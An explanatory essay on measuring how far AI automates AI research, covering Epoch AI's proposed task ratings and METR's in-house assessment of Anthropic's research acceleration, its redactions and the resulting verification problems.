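Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. Its entries are too vague to show how much of AI research a machine can do. For example, one task listed for computer scientists is roughly to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list of over sixty tasks, in six categories that follow the research cycle.

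The proposal rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. Tasks in the category for running things, for example, include monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping models available to users. A rating of 2 means AI speeds up parts of the task but a person mostly directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement.

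That detail is useful because progress can be very uneven within a category. OpenAI's agents were far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that runs models for users, and a single figure for "running things" would hide the difference. Rating partial automation also gives forecasters something to watch long before AI can do a whole job. METR said that Anthropic's February argument overlooked this stage of partial automation.

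The ratings are the proposal's weak point. Epoch AI's researchers assigned them by judgment, working mostly from outside the companies, and they call the ratings quite subjective. They also don't know which tasks AI would have to automate before research sped up dramatically. If 55 tasks reached 5 and the other five stayed at 2, the average would be 4.75, which could mean that AI research was nearly automatic or that people were still doing everything that limited its speed. Future AI systems also might not need to do some of the tasks, such as writing memos for one another.

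Companies could replace many of these judgments with data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures they could track, including how researchers divide their time, how much staff think AI helps them, and what share of research spending goes on capital. A sudden shift in researchers' time from coding to supervising agents might show up before any benchmark score changed. Collecting such figures would take a company little effort, but outsiders would only get an early signal if the company published them promptly. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* suggests that people pick real tasks from their own work, try AI on them and repeat the exercise regularly, which they can do without anyone's permission.

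### An evaluator inside Anthropic

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced plans to assess whole companies as well as individual models. A year later, METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about half a person-year in total. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

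The public evidence for the estimate that the rate of progress had roughly doubled comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR's best estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so even an evaluator inside the company can't entirely avoid the problem.

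Inside access was most valuable for working out what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that it wasn't faster growth in training compute. METR also found that AI still couldn't independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

If AI doubles the overall rate of progress, it must be making researchers much more than twice as productive, as Cotra explains. Suppose progress is normally one unit a year, half from growth in computing power and half from better software. To double the total while computing power grows at its old rate, software has to contribute 1.5 units a year instead of 0.5, so it must improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If that matters as much as their labour, software progress rises only with the square root of labour, and AI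 has to make their labour nine times as productive to triple it. Cotra's range for this gain is four to nine times at the start of the acceleration and perhaps ten by now, because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

These figures are very hard to reconcile with the 1.04 to 1.2 from METR's study of programmers. The programmers used older, public models and did different work, and the study probably missed many of the people AI helped most. But METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration could also be too high. If the true acceleration were 1.4, then by the same reasoning labour would need to be only about 3.2 times as productive, even if AI caused all of the acceleration.

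Outsiders can't resolve this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That may be the assessment's most important finding for forecasters, and it is one of the hardest to check.

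Anthropic also controlled what METR could examine. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

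A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic's reply of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), broadly accepts METR's conclusions but refuses to give the committee the redacted material because it could help other AI developers. White concedes that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report, which would at least let someone outside the industry judge the evidence without releasing it to competitors.

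The assessment covers more of what matters to a forecast of automated research than any benchmark does, and it appeared only a week after METR's staff finished at Anthropic. Even so, the public did not learn until November that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold by mid-July. A permanent team could report sooner. At the same staffing level, keeping evaluators at five companies all year would take only twelve or thirteen people, so the main obstacle is persuading the companies to admit them and let them publish their findings.
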